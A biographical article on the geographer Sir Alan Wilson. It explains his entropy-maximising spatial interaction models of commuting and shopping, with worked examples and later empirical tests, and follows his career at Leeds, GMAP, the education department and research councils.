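# Sir Alan Wilson: from entropy-based urban models to the Alan Turing Institute

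## From particle physics to modelling city traffic, 1960–1970

Sir Alan Wilson (born 1939) is a British mathematician turned geographer who builds computer models of cities. In the 1960s he adapted a piece of nineteenth-century physics to predict how many people travel between each pair of places in a city, and transport planners came to use his method widely. He later ran the University of Leeds, a government directorate for higher education and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the Royal Society's profile, *Sir Alan Wilson FBA FRS*.

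In *Sir Alan Wilson*, a short memoir published in 2012 in the newsletter of the Regional Science Association International, Wilson described his early career as a run of lucky accidents. He read mathematics at Cambridge, graduated in 1960 and wanted to earn his living as a mathematician. While an undergraduate, he had a summer job at the Rutherford Laboratory, then a new centre for particle physics at Harwell, which led to a full-time post there as a Scientific Officer. He was pleased enough with the title to enter "scientist" as his profession in his new passport. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Sir Alan Wilson* (2017), he recalled that his teachers at Cambridge had included Fred Hoyle for general relativity and Paul Dirac for quantum mechanics.

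At the Rutherford, Wilson wrote a very large program to analyse the bubble chamber experiments that British groups were running at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. A bubble chamber is a tank of liquid, held close to boiling, in which a charged particle leaves a trail of bubbles that a camera can record. The program used these trails to work out what had happened in each collision. Some of the work took him to Geneva, and he later thought the work had been very good training in what was then front-line computing.

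Within a couple of years he had tired of particle physics, which he found highly competitive, and wanted work that was more useful to society but would still let him be a mathematician. He began applying for university jobs in the social sciences. In 2012 he reckoned that he had sent 30 or 40 applications without a response, and he told Times Higher Education it was 30. Most social science at the time used little mathematics, as he pointed out, which helps explain the lack of responses.

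Wilson joined the Labour Party in 1962 "to do something different". He lived in Summertown, a prosperous part of north Oxford where the party had very few members, and within months he was ward secretary. Early in 1963 both of Labour's candidates for the coming local election left the city. The rule book required the ward's chairman and secretary to stand instead, and Wilson came bottom of the poll but enjoyed the experience. The next year he got himself selected for East Ward, where Labour had not had a councillor since 1945, and won the seat by four votes after four recounts. He sat on Oxford City Council for three years. In 2017 he still considered this an important early experience that had convinced him politics could change things for the better.

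Wilson found a way out of physics when an old school friend introduced him to a small group of economists at Oxford's Institute of Economics and Statistics. They had a grant from the Ministry of Transport to study cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's cost with its monetary value to everyone it affects. Much of a new road's value is the time it saves travellers, so the economists needed to know how many people would travel between different parts of a city. This required a computer model, and they had nobody to build one. Wilson agreed to do all their mathematics and computing, and in return they would teach him economics.

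Accounts disagree on when Wilson moved from the Rutherford to the Oxford institute. Academia Europaea's *Sir Alan Wilson*, which includes a full CV, lists him at the Rutherford from 1961 to 1964 and at Oxford from 1964, while others date the move to 1963. The later date fits better with Wilson's own account, in which he met the economists after winning his council seat, because he lost his first election in May 1963.

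Nearly all urban modellers were in the United States, and Wilson toured the country to meet them. He travelled with the economists Christopher Foster and Michael Beesley, who also served on the road pricing panel that R. J. Smeed chaired. Their hosts included Jack Lowry, known for his *Model of Metropolis*, and Britton Harris, with whom Wilson wrote an influential paper on shopping centres in 1978.

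### The Ministry and the Centre for Environmental Studies

In 1966 Wilson moved with Foster to the Ministry of Transport in London, where he set up the Mathematical Advisory Unit to build computer models of transport for planning and policy. The unit grew to about 40 people. Wilson should have been an Economic Adviser, but the civil service economists would not accept someone who was not a proper economist, so the Ministry made him Mathematical Adviser as a compromise.

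The unit was part of the Ministry's new interest in planning. It came under the Economic Planning Directorate. In a written answer recorded in Hansard, *HC Deb 08 August 1966 vol 733 c278W* (1966), the Minister of Transport, Barbara Castle, promised that the directorate would keep in close touch with everyone else who did economic planning for transport, so that their work fed into national plans. The National Archives' *Transport Ministries* lists 35 of the unit's files, on planning studies, on projects within and between cities, and on research. Wilson gave his years there as 1966–68, but Academia Europaea ends them in 1967. The unit continued after he left, under the Ministry until 1970 and then under the Department of the Environment.

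Wilson got his next job through a seminar on transport models that he gave to the civil engineers at University College London. As he walked away down Gower Street, Professor Henry Chilver, who had been in the audience, caught up with him. Chilver had just become director of a new research centre, the Centre for Environmental Studies, and asked whether Wilson would like to be his assistant director. Wilson remarked that the talk had in effect been a job interview, of a kind that no personnel department would now allow.

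The Ford Foundation, an American charity, and the Ministry of Housing and Local Government jointly funded the Centre. From 1968 to 1970 Wilson built up its own research team and ran its programme of grants to others. He also widened his subject from the trips people make to a "comprehensive urban model" of the whole city, which he was still working on in 2012. He first presented the model at a conference in London, but his paper was, by his own admission, far too long, and he was nearing the end of his introduction when the chairman told him that he had about five minutes left.

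In 1969 Wilson founded the journal *Environment and Planning*, now called *Environment and Planning A*, which he edited until 1991. The same year he published an article, "Forecasting planning", in which he looked ahead to 1980 and argued that what he foresaw was already possible. Wilson (2021) returned to the article half a century later in *A forecast's jubilee* and judged that planners had only very partially achieved what he had argued for. By October 1970, when he left London for a chair of geography at Leeds, he had worked in the social sciences for about six years, and his reputation there rested on his work on the first problem he had been given.

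### The gravity model and its flaw

The Oxford economists needed someone to fill in a table. Divide a city into zones, list the zones where people live down the side and the zones where they work along the top, and enter in each cell the number of people who travel from the one to the other. A model that predicts such a table, whether for people, goods or money, is a spatial interaction model. When Wilson took up the subject the usual choice was the gravity model, which American engineers had developed by analogy with Newton's law of gravitation. In Newton's law the pull between two bodies rises with the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. With zones for bodies and trips for pull, the model becomes:

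T_ij = K O_i D_j f(c_ij)

Here T_ij is the number of trips from zone i to zone j. O_i is the number of trips that start in zone i, which for journeys to work is the number of workers who live there, and D_j is the number that end in zone j, or the number of jobs there. The cost of travel between the two zones is c_ij, in distance, time or money, and f is a function that gets smaller as that cost rises. K is a constant that the analyst sets so that the predictions match the observed trips as closely as possible. Newton's inverse square is only one choice for f. In human travel the flow typically falls off more slowly than that, as Senior (1979), in *From gravity modelling to entropy maximizing*, explained. (Martyn Senior was a colleague of Wilson's at Leeds and wrote as an advocate of Wilson's approach, but his arithmetic is easy to check.)

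Transport planners forecast in four steps: how many trips start and end in each zone, which origins go with which destinations, what means of transport people use, and which routes they take. The first step supplies the totals O_i and D_j, and the gravity model does the second. The trips in each row of the table should therefore add up to O_i, and those in each column to D_j, but nothing in the equation ensures that they do.

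An imaginary town has two districts. North has 80 workers and 80 jobs, South has 40 of each, and each of the 120 workers makes one trip to work. Travel costs 1 within a district and 2 between districts, and f is Newton's inverse square, so f is 1 within a district and 1/4 between districts. Setting K at 1/80 gives the correct total of 120 trips. In the last column of the table, K stays the same while the numbers of workers and jobs double in both districts.

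| Journey to work | Cost | Predicted trips, 120 workers | Predicted trips, 240 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| North to North | 1 | 80 | 320 |
| North to South | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| South to North | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| South to South | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | | 120 | 480 |

Even before the doubling, the model predicts 90 commuters from a district where 80 workers live. After it, the model predicts 480 trips by 240 workers, or two journeys to work each. This happens because the equation multiplies O_i by D_j, so doubling both quadruples the trips. Senior ran the same test on a made-up city with two residential and three employment zones, and every flow again quadrupled. Real forecasts rarely double everything at once, but the model will tend to exaggerate change wherever homes and jobs grow or shrink together.

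How much this mismatch matters depends on what the analyst uses for O_i and D_j. Most early users of the model used stand-ins, such as a zone's population or its acreage of industrial land, which the number of trips would not be expected to equal. If O_i and D_j are themselves counts of trips, the mismatch is an error. One might still defend the model by letting it predict the zone totals itself, without the planners' first step, but Senior thought this required more accuracy than the model had.

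Engineers who had roads to plan repaired the equation. The grand total is easy to mend, because the analyst can work K out afresh for each forecast. In the imaginary town K then drops from 1/80 to 1/160 after the doubling, and the model predicts 240 trips. But 180 of them start in North, where only 160 workers now live. One constant cannot put every zone right, so the engineers brought in correction factors that vary from zone to zone. The standard version that the University of Idaho teaches comes, in the notation above and without some further adjustments for particular pairs of zones, to this:

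T_ij = O_i × [ D_j f(c_ij) / Σ_j D_j f(c_ij) ]

Σ_j means "add over all destinations". Each destination gets a weight, D_j f(c_ij), which is large if the destination has many jobs and is easy to reach, and the bracket is the destination's share of the total weight. Since the shares add up to one, the trips out of zone i must add up to O_i. Doubling the workers and the jobs now doubles the trips, because the extra factor of two in D_j appears in both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels.

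For the original 120 workers, the new formula keeps about 71 of North's 80 at home and sends the other 9 south. But about 84 people still arrive for North's 80 jobs, so the engineer needs a second set of multipliers, one for each destination. Modellers now call both sets balancing factors. Brockwell and Wilson (2024), in *Routes to Interdisciplinarity 4*, called them "fudge factors", which was fair in the 1960s, when engineers had added them because the totals were wrong without them. The repaired model was still justified only by an analogy between commuters and planets, and, as Senior complained, it still didn't explain how the flows between zones arise from what individual commuters do.

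Wilson started from this equation when he came back to Oxford to build the economists' model, and some of its terms looked familiar. As a student he had studied statistical mechanics at length. This branch of physics derives the behaviour of a gas as a whole from the states of its molecules. Ludwig Boltzmann, one of its founders, could not follow the molecules one by one because there are far too many. The theory instead gives each possible state a weight that depends on its energy, and divides that weight by the sum of all the weights to get the state's probability. Physicists call this sum the partition function. The engineers' formula also has a sum of weights in the denominator, with destinations in place of states and the cost of travel in place of energy.

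The match was not exact, and Brockwell and Wilson called the factors only "something like" partition functions. Wilson's publisher, introducing *Entropy in Urban and Regional Modelling* (1970), the book that grew out of the idea, dates the realisation to 1966, his last year in Oxford and his first at the Ministry. That year he also wrote an unpublished note for the Ministry comparing gravity models in the physical and social sciences. He always put the discovery down to the luck of having attended the right lectures. He had seen that the engineers' equations were, in his words, "more Boltzmann and statistical mechanics than Newton and gravity". If so, the correction factors might follow from the statistics of a large crowd of travellers, and he set about reworking Boltzmann's mathematics with people in place of molecules.

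## The entropy-maximising model and its extension to changing cities

Boltzmann's method counts the vast number of ways a gas's molecules can be arranged at a given temperature and pressure. Physicists call each detailed arrangement a microstate, and the overall condition that an observer can measure a macrostate. The more microstates a macrostate has, the higher its entropy. If every microstate is equally likely, the macrostate with the most microstates is the most probable, as Netto, Peres and Cacholas explain in *Entropy and the City* (2024). Wilson published his version in 1967 as "A statistical theory of spatial distribution models". In it, a microstate specifies where each individual lives and works, and the macrostate is the planners' table of flows.

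### The derivation

Suppose N people travel in all. The number of individual arrangements that produce a given table is:

W = N! / ∏ T_ij!

N! is N × (N − 1) × … × 1, the number of orders in which N people can stand in line. The symbol ∏ means "multiply over all cells of the table". Dividing by T_ij! counts orders that differ only in the order of people within one cell as the same.

Suppose four travellers, two from each of two home zones, commute to two work zones with two jobs each. If each home zone sends one person to each work zone, the number of possible arrangements, W, is 4!, or 24. If neighbours work in the same zone, W is 4!/(2! × 2!), or 6, and there are two of these extreme patterns, one for each way of pairing home zones with work zones. So 24 of the 36 possible arrangements give the even pattern. The imbalance grows very fast with the number of travellers. With 120, the even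 pattern arises in more than 10^34 times as many ways as either extreme.

On its own, this reasoning would spread commuters over the whole city regardless of distance. Wilson therefore counted only the tables that agree with three things a planner might know: how many trips start in each zone, how many end in each zone, and the total spent on travel, C.

Σ_j T_ij = O_i

Σ_i T_ij = D_j

Σ_ij T_ij c_ij = C

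The task is to find the table with the largest W that meets all three. It is easier to maximise ln W, which peaks at the same table and turns the product into a sum. For large numbers ln T! is close to T ln T − T (Stirling's approximation), so a small increase in T_ij changes ln W at the rate −ln T_ij. The method of Lagrange multipliers then gives each constraint a multiplier, which works like a price: λ_i for each origin, μ_j for each destination and β for travel cost. At the maximum, every cell satisfies:

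−ln T_ij = λ_i + μ_j + β c_ij

Taking exponentials, and writing exp(−λ_i) as A_i O_i and exp(−μ_j) as B_j D_j, gives Wilson's model:

T_ij = A_i B_j O_i D_j exp(−β c_ij)

Putting this back into the first two constraints gives the balancing factors:

A_i = 1 / Σ_j B_j D_j exp(−β c_ij)

B_j = 1 / Σ_i A_i O_i exp(−β c_ij)

These are the engineers' correction factors, which now follow from the counting. Each set depends on the other, so a computer starts with every B_j at 1, calculates the A_i, uses them to recalculate the B_j, and repeats until the values settle. Researchers still give the derivation in much this form, as in *Distilling human mobility models with symbolic regression* (2025).

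The remaining multiplier, β, measures how strongly cost deters travel. When β = 0, flows depend only on the zone totals. As β rises, the table approaches the one that fills every job at the lowest total travel cost. In physics, the same quantity is the inverse of temperature.

A town with two zones, each with 60 workers and 60 jobs, illustrates the model. Travel costs 1 within a zone and 2 between zones, and the 120 workers together spend 160. They would spend 120 if they all worked in their own zone and 180 if they ignored cost. A total of 160 means that 40 people from each zone stay and 20 cross. One extra unit of cost therefore halves the flow, so exp(−β) is 1/2 and β is ln 2, or about 0.69. With both B_j at 1, each A_i is 1/45, and the flow within each zone is 60 × 60 × 1/2 × 1/45 = 40. If the numbers of workers and jobs double and β stays the same, each A_i falls to 1/90 and the flows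 double to 80 and 40. The original gravity model would have quadrupled them.

In a town this small, only one table fits the totals and the cost, so maximising entropy makes no difference. But a city of 100 zones has 10,000 flows, and the three kinds of constraint supply only 200 independent equations. An enormous number of tables satisfy them, and the model uses the one with the highest entropy.

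### The book of 1970 and the family of 1971

*Entropy in Urban and Regional Modelling* took the method beyond the journey to work. Its chapters apply it to the choice of transport and route, to goods that move between regions and to the location of activities, and the last deals with missing information. In 1971 Wilson arranged the models as a family, according to which totals the analyst knows. Where a total is unknown, a measure of attractiveness, W_j, takes its place. For a shopping centre this is usually floorspace. (W without a subscript still counts arrangements.)

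| Model | Known totals | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Grand total only | T_ij = K W_i W_j exp(−β c_ij) |
| Singly constrained, by origin | Trips or money leaving each zone | T_ij = A_i O_i W_j exp(−β c_ij) |
| Singly constrained, by destination | Trips or money reaching each zone | T_ij = B_j W_i D_j exp(−β c_ij) |
| Doubly constrained | Both | T_ij = A_i B_j O_i D_j exp(−β c_ij) |

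The singly constrained models proved the most fruitful because they also predict where activity locates. A retailer may know how much the residents of each district spend but not how much each shopping centre will take. Adding up the predicted flows of spending into a centre gives its revenue. Planners can add a hypothetical centre to the model to estimate how much it would earn and which rivals would lose sales. GMAP, a company Wilson helped to found at Leeds, later sold this service to retailers. With the constraint at the other end, the same model starts from the jobs in each zone and predicts where the workers will live.

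### People are not molecules

One objection is that a theory of gases doesn't explain why anyone takes a job across town. Senior's complaint about the gravity model would then also apply to a derivation that treats every arrangement of people as equally likely.

One reply is to drop the appeal to physics. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes had argued that entropy maximising is a rule of inference, and that statistical mechanics is just one application of it. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across Different Contexts* (2025), which applies the rule to rail journeys in Tokyo, states that the least biased probability distribution is the one with the highest entropy among those that fit the known constraints. On this reading, "equally likely" describes what the analyst doesn't know, and commuters may have any motives. The weakness is that the forecast then depends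 on the analyst's choice of constraints, and if an important one is left out, such as which workers have the skills for which jobs, the forecast will be wrong and nothing in the mathematics will show it.

Another reply came from economists' standard theory of choice, in which each person picks the option with the highest utility, or net benefit. Part of that utility depends on things the analyst can measure, such as travel cost, and the rest varies from person to person as if at random. If the random part follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the multinomial logit model, in which the probability of each option is its exponential weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Anas (1983), in *Discrete choice theory, information theory and the multinomial logit and gravity models*, proved that Wilson's 1967 model is identical to a logit model in which people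 choose a home and a workplace together. β then measures how much cost matters relative to the personal reasons the analyst cannot see.

So the model is compatible with deliberate choice. But because both derivations give the same equation, commuting data cannot show which is right.

Zheng, Takayasu and Takayasu (2026), in *Glassy dynamics of metropolitan human mobility frozen near the gravitational equilibrium*, simulated individual commuters to test whether people who move house to shorten their commute would ever bring a city to Wilson's pattern. In the simulation, two randomly chosen commuters consider swapping homes while keeping their jobs. They swap if this cuts their combined travel cost, and if it raises the cost, they swap with a probability that falls as the extra cost grows. In theory, this process ends at Wilson's pattern.

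The team set the parameters from about 30 million daily commutes recorded by smartphones in six Japanese metropolitan areas in 2023. With Tokyo's values, the simulated city got stuck. Runs that started from the real pattern, the pattern with the lowest travel cost and a random pattern had not converged after ten billion attempted swaps. Rearrangements that benefit three or more households often require one pair to accept a worse commute first, which pairs rarely do.

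This casts some doubt on the view that the model describes a city in equilibrium, though it doesn't prove that real cities get stuck. The simulation leaves out empty homes, which would make moving easier, and moving costs, which would make it harder. The phones' identifiers changed every night, so Zheng and colleagues could not track real households as they moved.

### The radiation model and the problem of β

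A planner has to adjust β until the model matches observed travel, so the model cannot be used in a region without a travel survey. Simini, González and colleagues (2011) made this one of six objections to gravity models in *A universal model for mobility and migration patterns*. They also objected that entropy maximising does not determine how flows fall with distance, which is partly true. The constraint on total cost produces the exponential, and if travellers respond to the logarithm of cost, the same derivation gives the older power law, c_ij^(−β), but the analyst must still decide how people perceive cost.

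Their alternative, which *Nature* published in 2012, is the radiation model. Each worker takes the nearest job that beats the best offer at home. If T_i commuters leave place i, which has population m_i, the number who go to place j, with population n_j, is:

T_ij = T_i m_i n_j / [(m_i + s_ij)(m_i + n_j + s_ij)]

Here s_ij is the number of people who live outside i but closer to it than j is. The model has no parameters to fit. The team compared two pairs of American counties with similar populations and distances. Their gravity equation predicted the same flow for both pairs, but 44 people commuted between the Utah pair and only 6 between the Alabama pair. The radiation model predicted the difference correctly because Utah has fewer competing jobs nearby.

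However, the equation they criticised had no balancing factors. In Wilson's constrained models, A_i rises when few other destinations are within reach, so these models would also predict more people travelling between the Utah counties.

Tests on other data have mostly favoured gravity models. *Gravity vs Radiation Models* (Masucci, Serras and colleagues, 2012) used the 2001 census to test both models on commuting between 535 towns and cities in England and Wales. A gravity model accounted for 67% of the variation in flows and the radiation model for 36%. For commuting between London wards, the figures were 7% and zero. But this gravity model used a power law with separate exponents for the two populations. A simpler version, with an exponent only on distance, scored zero for England and Wales, and neither version was Wilson's model.

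Lenormand, Bassolas and Ramasco (2015), in *Systematic comparison of trip distribution laws and models*, compared the rival laws more fairly. Earlier studies, they pointed out, had often given the two laws different data, or held one to known totals and not the other. They gave both the same inputs and constraints, using census data from six countries and separately for London and Paris. The gravity law with an exponential, as in Wilson's derivation, did best overall. Constraints greatly improved the results under either law. On average, the unconstrained models assigned about 45% of commuters to the right pair of zones, and the doubly constrained ones about 65%. The exponential failed for commutes beyond about 50 km in France and 150 km in the United States, but no more than about 6% of commuters travel that far.

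They also largely answered the complaint about β. In their data, β was roughly 0.3 × S^(−0.18), where S is the average area of a zone. Using this estimate instead of a fitted value reduced the exponential model's score by at most 4%.

Results on the exponential are less consistent. In *Limits of Predictability in Commuting Flows in the Absence of Data*, Yang, Herrera, González and colleagues (2014) found that a power law worked better in the western United States. With it, the doubly constrained model beat the radiation model at the scale of daily trips. In Japan, Zheng and colleagues got the best fit from a curve between the exponential and the power law, in which an extra minute matters less on a long journey. In Tokyo, this raised the share of commuters in the right cell only slightly, from 52.6% to 53.3%.

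### Shopping centres that grow and shrink

All these models take the city as given. In 1978 Harris and Wilson let the shopping centres change. Residents of zone i spend O_i, and centre j receives a share of it in proportion to W_j^α exp(−β c_ij), where W_j is the centre's floorspace. The exponent α measures how much shoppers value size. Adding up over all residential zones gives the centre's revenue:

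D_j = Σ_i O_i W_j^α exp(−β c_ij) / Σ_k W_k^α exp(−β c_ik)

The centre then grows if its revenue exceeds its costs and shrinks if it doesn't:

dW_j/dt = ε (D_j − K W_j)

K is now the cost of running a unit of floorspace, and ε sets the speed of change. The centre stops changing when revenue equals cost.

The outcome depends on whether α is above or below 1. Suppose two centres of size 60 and 40 are equally far from all their customers, who spend 100 between them, and K is 1. At α = 2 the larger centre receives 3,600/(3,600 + 1,600) of the money, or about 69. Its costs are only 60, so it grows until the smaller centre disappears. At α = 0.5 it receives about 55, which does not cover its costs, so it shrinks and the other grows until both reach 50. At α = 1 revenue equals cost for both, and neither changes size. A slight change in shoppers' preferences can therefore take a town from two centres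 to one.

At α = 2 the centre that started ahead won. Osawa, Akamatsu and Kogure (2020) show in *Stochastic Stability of Agglomeration Patterns in an Urban Retail Model* that whenever α is above 1, the concentration of all shops in any single zone is stable, so a city has at least as many possible end states as zones. Patterns with several centres can also be stable. The model's forecast therefore depends on the city's initial state.

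Wilson later generalised the approach under the name "Boltzmann–Lotka–Volterra". Osawa and colleagues date the method to 2007, though Wilson's journal article on it came out in 2008. In the fast, Boltzmann part, shoppers and commuters adjust to the city as it stands, and entropy maximising gives their flows. The slow part changes the city itself, with equations like those Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised in the 1920s for competing species. In 2008 Wilson multiplied the right-hand side of the growth equation by W_j, so that large centres respond faster, as large populations do, but the points of balance stay the same. blvim's *Theoretical Background*, the documentation of a free software package for these models, compares this version with the earlier one. Researchers have since applied the method to health care, logistics, crime and archaeology. Wilson himself had earlier worked with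 Tracey Rihll on the settlements of ancient Greece.

### Testing the growth model on London

Unpredictable events also make real centres grow or shrink. *Stochastic Modelling of Urban Structure* (Ellam, Girolami and colleagues, 2017), which Wilson co-wrote and the Royal Society published in 2018, added random shocks to the 2008 equation, along with a small constant that keeps centres from vanishing. The resulting model gives every possible pattern of centres a probability, and in the long run these probabilities do not depend on the city's initial pattern. Analysts can also use the model to estimate α and β from the sizes of the centres alone, which is an advantage because floorspace data are easier to find than data on shopping trips.

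They tried it on 49 London town centres and the spending power of 625 wards. The estimate of α was 1.17, give or take 0.01, when they assumed small shocks, and 0.35, give or take 0.28, when they assumed large ones. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the tipping point, and the analyst chooses the size of the shocks in advance, so the sizes of London's centres did not settle whether its shoppers favour size strongly enough to drive small centres out. The researchers acknowledged that the second estimate was too uncertain to be of much use and warned against overconfidence in the first.

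Piovani, Molinero and Wilson (2018), in *Urban retail dynamics*, ran the version without shocks on 20,707 London postcodes with shops. As they raised α, centres merged into fewer and larger clusters, with a clear transition at α = 1 for every β they tried. The clusters also resembled those in London's road network. The tipping point therefore also appears in a model of a whole city, though the test does not show where London lies relative to it.

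Wilkinson, Emms and Evans (2018) ran the most severe test of these models in *Dynamical Analysis of Spatial Interaction Models*. They scattered 1,000 equal settlements at random, treated each model's flows as permanent migration, and let the populations evolve. They tried about eighty models, including ones in which attractiveness rises as a power of size, and none of the existing ones produced a realistic range of city sizes. With Wilson's singly constrained model, the biggest cities were too small and the smallest too big. Because migration differs from commuting and shopping, this does not count against the models' ordinary use, but it does suggest that size and distance are not enough to explain how cities grow. The team got much better results when a town's attractiveness also depended on what was a short trip away.

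Theorists are still studying the multiple end states. Osawa and colleagues showed that the stable patterns of the Harris–Wilson model are peaks of a single function, and that under small random shocks the highest peak is the most likely outcome. That outcome has fewer centres when travel is cheaper or α is higher. blvim includes the 2025 form of the function. *Preferential centrality with a density penalty* (2026) describes a model with the same loop, in which activity draws visitors and visitors create activity. Its measure of attraction includes a fixed capacity for each zone, such as the area available for building, so a zone that people can reach never loses all its visitors.

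## Leeds, Whitehall and the research councils, 1970–2016

By the end of the 1960s universities were competing for people who could bring mathematics into the social sciences, and Wilson had three serious approaches, from geography, economics and town planning. He chose geography at Leeds because he thought the subject was broad and had a record of taking in outsiders. He had no doctorate, and a trade paper pointed out in a headline that Leeds had appointed a geography professor with no qualifications in geography.

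Wilson remembered the 1970s as very productive. Large grants paid for teams of modellers, and within a few years he was head of department. In the mid-1970s he spent three weeks each summer lecturing at the University of Pennsylvania, and his work with Britton Harris during those years led to their 1978 model of shopping centres.

### GMAP

Research money became scarce at the end of the 1970s. On Boxing Day, probably in 1983, Wilson and his colleague Martin Clarke were watching a race from Kempton on television in a bar at Wetherby racecourse when they had the idea of selling their models. They hoped management consultants would do the marketing, but none would, so they did everything themselves in their spare time. They worked out the average length of a garden path in rural Oxfordshire for the Post Office, then predicted how many people would use a dry ski slope planned for Bradford. They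 also stood outside Marks and Spencer in Leeds asking customers where they had come from, until the management moved them on.

Then the high street chain W H Smith and the car maker Toyota gave them substantial contracts, which let them start hiring. The business became GMAP, with Clarke as managing director, and the university set it up as a company in 1990. It used spatial interaction models to advise clients on where to open, move or close their outlets. At its peak it employed 120 people, most of them recruited from Leeds's geography students. According to the University of Leeds' *Retail network research influences location decision-making and improves effectiveness*, Ford used the methods to reorganise its dealerships, and the Halifax used them to plan how to combine its branches with those of the Leeds Permanent Building Society. Later clients included ExxonMobil, for its petrol stations,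 and Adidas, for which GMAP studied 45 Chinese cities.

This is fair evidence that large companies found the models worth paying for, some of them for many years. But Leeds wrote the case study for a national assessment of university research, so it had a strong incentive to present the work favourably, and the study does not compare GMAP's forecasts with the shops' later sales.

The university sold GMAP in 1997. Wilson sold his own stake to an American corporation for a reputed gain of about £1 million, according to Times Higher Education's *The top adviser with 'some interesting joining up to do'* (2004). He stayed on as a director until 2000, according to his CV at Academia Europaea, but the official register, Companies House's *Company Overview for GMAP LIMITED (03418634)*, dates his resignation to March 2001. GMAP later became a subsidiary of the Skipton Building Society and then part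 of the credit-reference company TransUnion, which eventually sold GMAP to its managers.

### Running the university

Wilson moved into university management during the 1980s, first as chairman of the board for social and economic studies and law, a role much like a modern dean's. In 1989 he became pro-vice-chancellor, deputy to the vice-chancellor, the university's chief executive. Leeds then had only one deputy, and the job was bigger than usual because the vice-chancellor also chaired the national committee of vice-chancellors and spent much of his time in London. Wilson succeeded him as vice-chancellor on 1 October 1991 and stayed until 2004.

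Wilson thought the university "rather sleepy" and short of money. He told Times Higher Education in 2017 that his solution was to grow, and to devolve budgets to departments so that they had a reason to recruit more students. A department with its own budget can spend the income from extra students on staff. If the central administration keeps that income, the department mainly gets more teaching to do.

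Leeds grew to between two and a half and three times its former size while Wilson was vice-chancellor. His own figures, given in 2017, were 13,000 students at the start and 33,000 at the end. David Normington, the most senior civil servant in the education department, put the rise at 11,000 to 32,000 in Times Higher Education's *V-c-turned-DG to do battle for sector but declares support for top ups* (2003), and the magazine used the same numbers a year later. Student numbers in Britain nearly doubled over roughly the same period, so Leeds outpaced the country but would probably have grown a good deal under any vice-chancellor. Normington also praised Wilson for developing a highly rated research university, but he was announcing Wilson's next job at the time and was unlikely to be critical.

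Wilson says he named the Russell Group, the association of large research universities. At its first meeting, the members argued for a long time without agreeing on a name. He proposed "Russell" because they were meeting in the Russell Hotel and because the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom he had admired since school, would give the group some intellectual respectability. He continued his own research when he could find time, but published less.

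### Director-General for Higher Education

Wilson was due to retire in 2004 and liked the prospect less and less. He had assumed that only part-time jobs were open to him, but the Department for Education and Skills, which had advertised twice for its first Director-General for Higher Education, approached him about the post. It announced his appointment in October 2003, and he started part-time on 1 February 2004 while he finished at Leeds.

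The job made him the department's senior civil servant for higher education policy. As a minister explained in Hansard (2004), he would sit on the department's board, advise ministers and ensure that the people and systems existed to carry out policy. His main task was a long-term strategy of investment and reform to support excellence and bring more people into universities. He would also explain the government's policy to the universities, which was delicate for someone who had just been one of their leaders. When he was appointed, he still chaired the research committee of Universities UK, the vice-chancellors' organisation, which that week had attacked the government's plan to concentrate research money in fewer places.

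He had less trouble with the government's other controversial plan, for "top-up" fees that could vary between universities, which many Labour MPs opposed. Wilson said that if quality and access depended on higher fees, "I have to vote for fees". Ministers had chosen the policy before he arrived, and it was law by the autumn of 2004, so he deserves little credit or blame for it. By 2017 he thought the mix of fees and government support was "probably now out of kilter".

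The government also created the Office for Fair Access, a regulator meant to help widen access to universities. In October 2004 the department had 38 applications to run it and had not yet chosen anyone. Wilson said the office would be doing its job well if Parliament had "the reassurance that applications and admissions are fair". This is a rather modest test, since Parliament might be reassured even if no more poor students got in. He later counted the office among his achievements in Whitehall, along with protected research funding and less bureaucracy. He cut the government's letter of guidance to the universities' funding body from tens of pages the year before he came to a handful.

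His most difficult assignment concerned the timing of university applications. Most students applied before they had their exam results, and universities made them conditional offers based on grades their teachers predicted. A review under Steven Schwartz had recommended that students apply once they knew their results. In September 2004 the Education Secretary, Charles Clarke, told Parliament that he had asked Wilson to lead the work (Hansard, 2004). Clarke thought the change would be fairer and would give students whose families had no tradition of higher education more confidence to apply to leading universities.

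Wilson called it an "idea whose time has come" and argued that half of all predictions were wrong. He also accepted that the change might be "too painful", since schools and universities might have to alter their timetables. In September 2005 the department published his working group's proposals for consultation. *University admissions shake-up announced* describes the two main options. Either nobody would apply formally until the results were out, or universities would fill some places beforehand and hold others back. A first stage, planned for 2008, would let students apply to four universities instead of six. It would also change clearing, the system that fills leftover places, to favour the best-qualified applicants over the quickest.

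The consultation, which ran until 5 December, went against both options. The evidence on predictions was also less straightforward than Wilson's figure implied. Admissions statistics suggested that 55% were wrong, but most of these were too high. Only about 9% of predictions were too low, though these harmed poorer students most. Ministers continued to say they wanted reform, and a later government consulted on the idea again in 2021. It gave up in February 2022, saying that support was not strong enough for "such a major upheaval", according to Times Higher Education's *Post-qualification admissions reforms in England scrapped* (2022). Two thirds of respondents to the 2021 consultation liked the principle, but 60% thought the proposed models were no better than the existing system, or worse, according to Schools Week's *Ministers scrap plans for post-qualification admissions*.

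Wilson left the department in 2006 according to his CV, or in 2007 according to his interview with Times Higher Education. He recalled spending "almost three years" in the post, which suggests he left at the end of 2006. He was then briefly Master of Corpus Christi, the Cambridge college where he had been a student, in 2006–07.

### University College London and the Arts and Humanities Research Council

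In 2007 Wilson returned to research as a professor at University College London's Centre for Advanced Spatial Analysis, joining his old friend and fellow modeller Mike Batty. His subject had come back into fashion as part of complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, and grants were easier to get again. In about 2010 he began a five-year project on "global dynamics" with £2.5 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. It covered migration, trade, security and development aid, and paid for about six research posts and five doctoral students. The move from cities to countries was natural because migration or trade between countries can be set out in the same kind of table as commuting between zones. He also taught graduate students and turned his course on urban modelling into a book, *The Science of Cities and Regions* (2012).

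In December 2007 he became chair of the Arts and Humanities Research Council, which distributes public money for research in subjects such as history, philosophy and design. The post took about 24 days a year and paid £16,430, according to the government announcement *David Willetts reappoints Arts and Humanities Research Council chair*, and the council was to receive just under £100 million in 2011–12. Wilson found that making the case for the humanities could be an uphill struggle. In an interview, he argued that humanities research underpins much of the creative industries and that the humanities attract many of the overseas students who come to Britain. These are economic arguments, presumably the kind that persuade a finance ministry, but he also said he would like the main motive for supporting universities to be educational.

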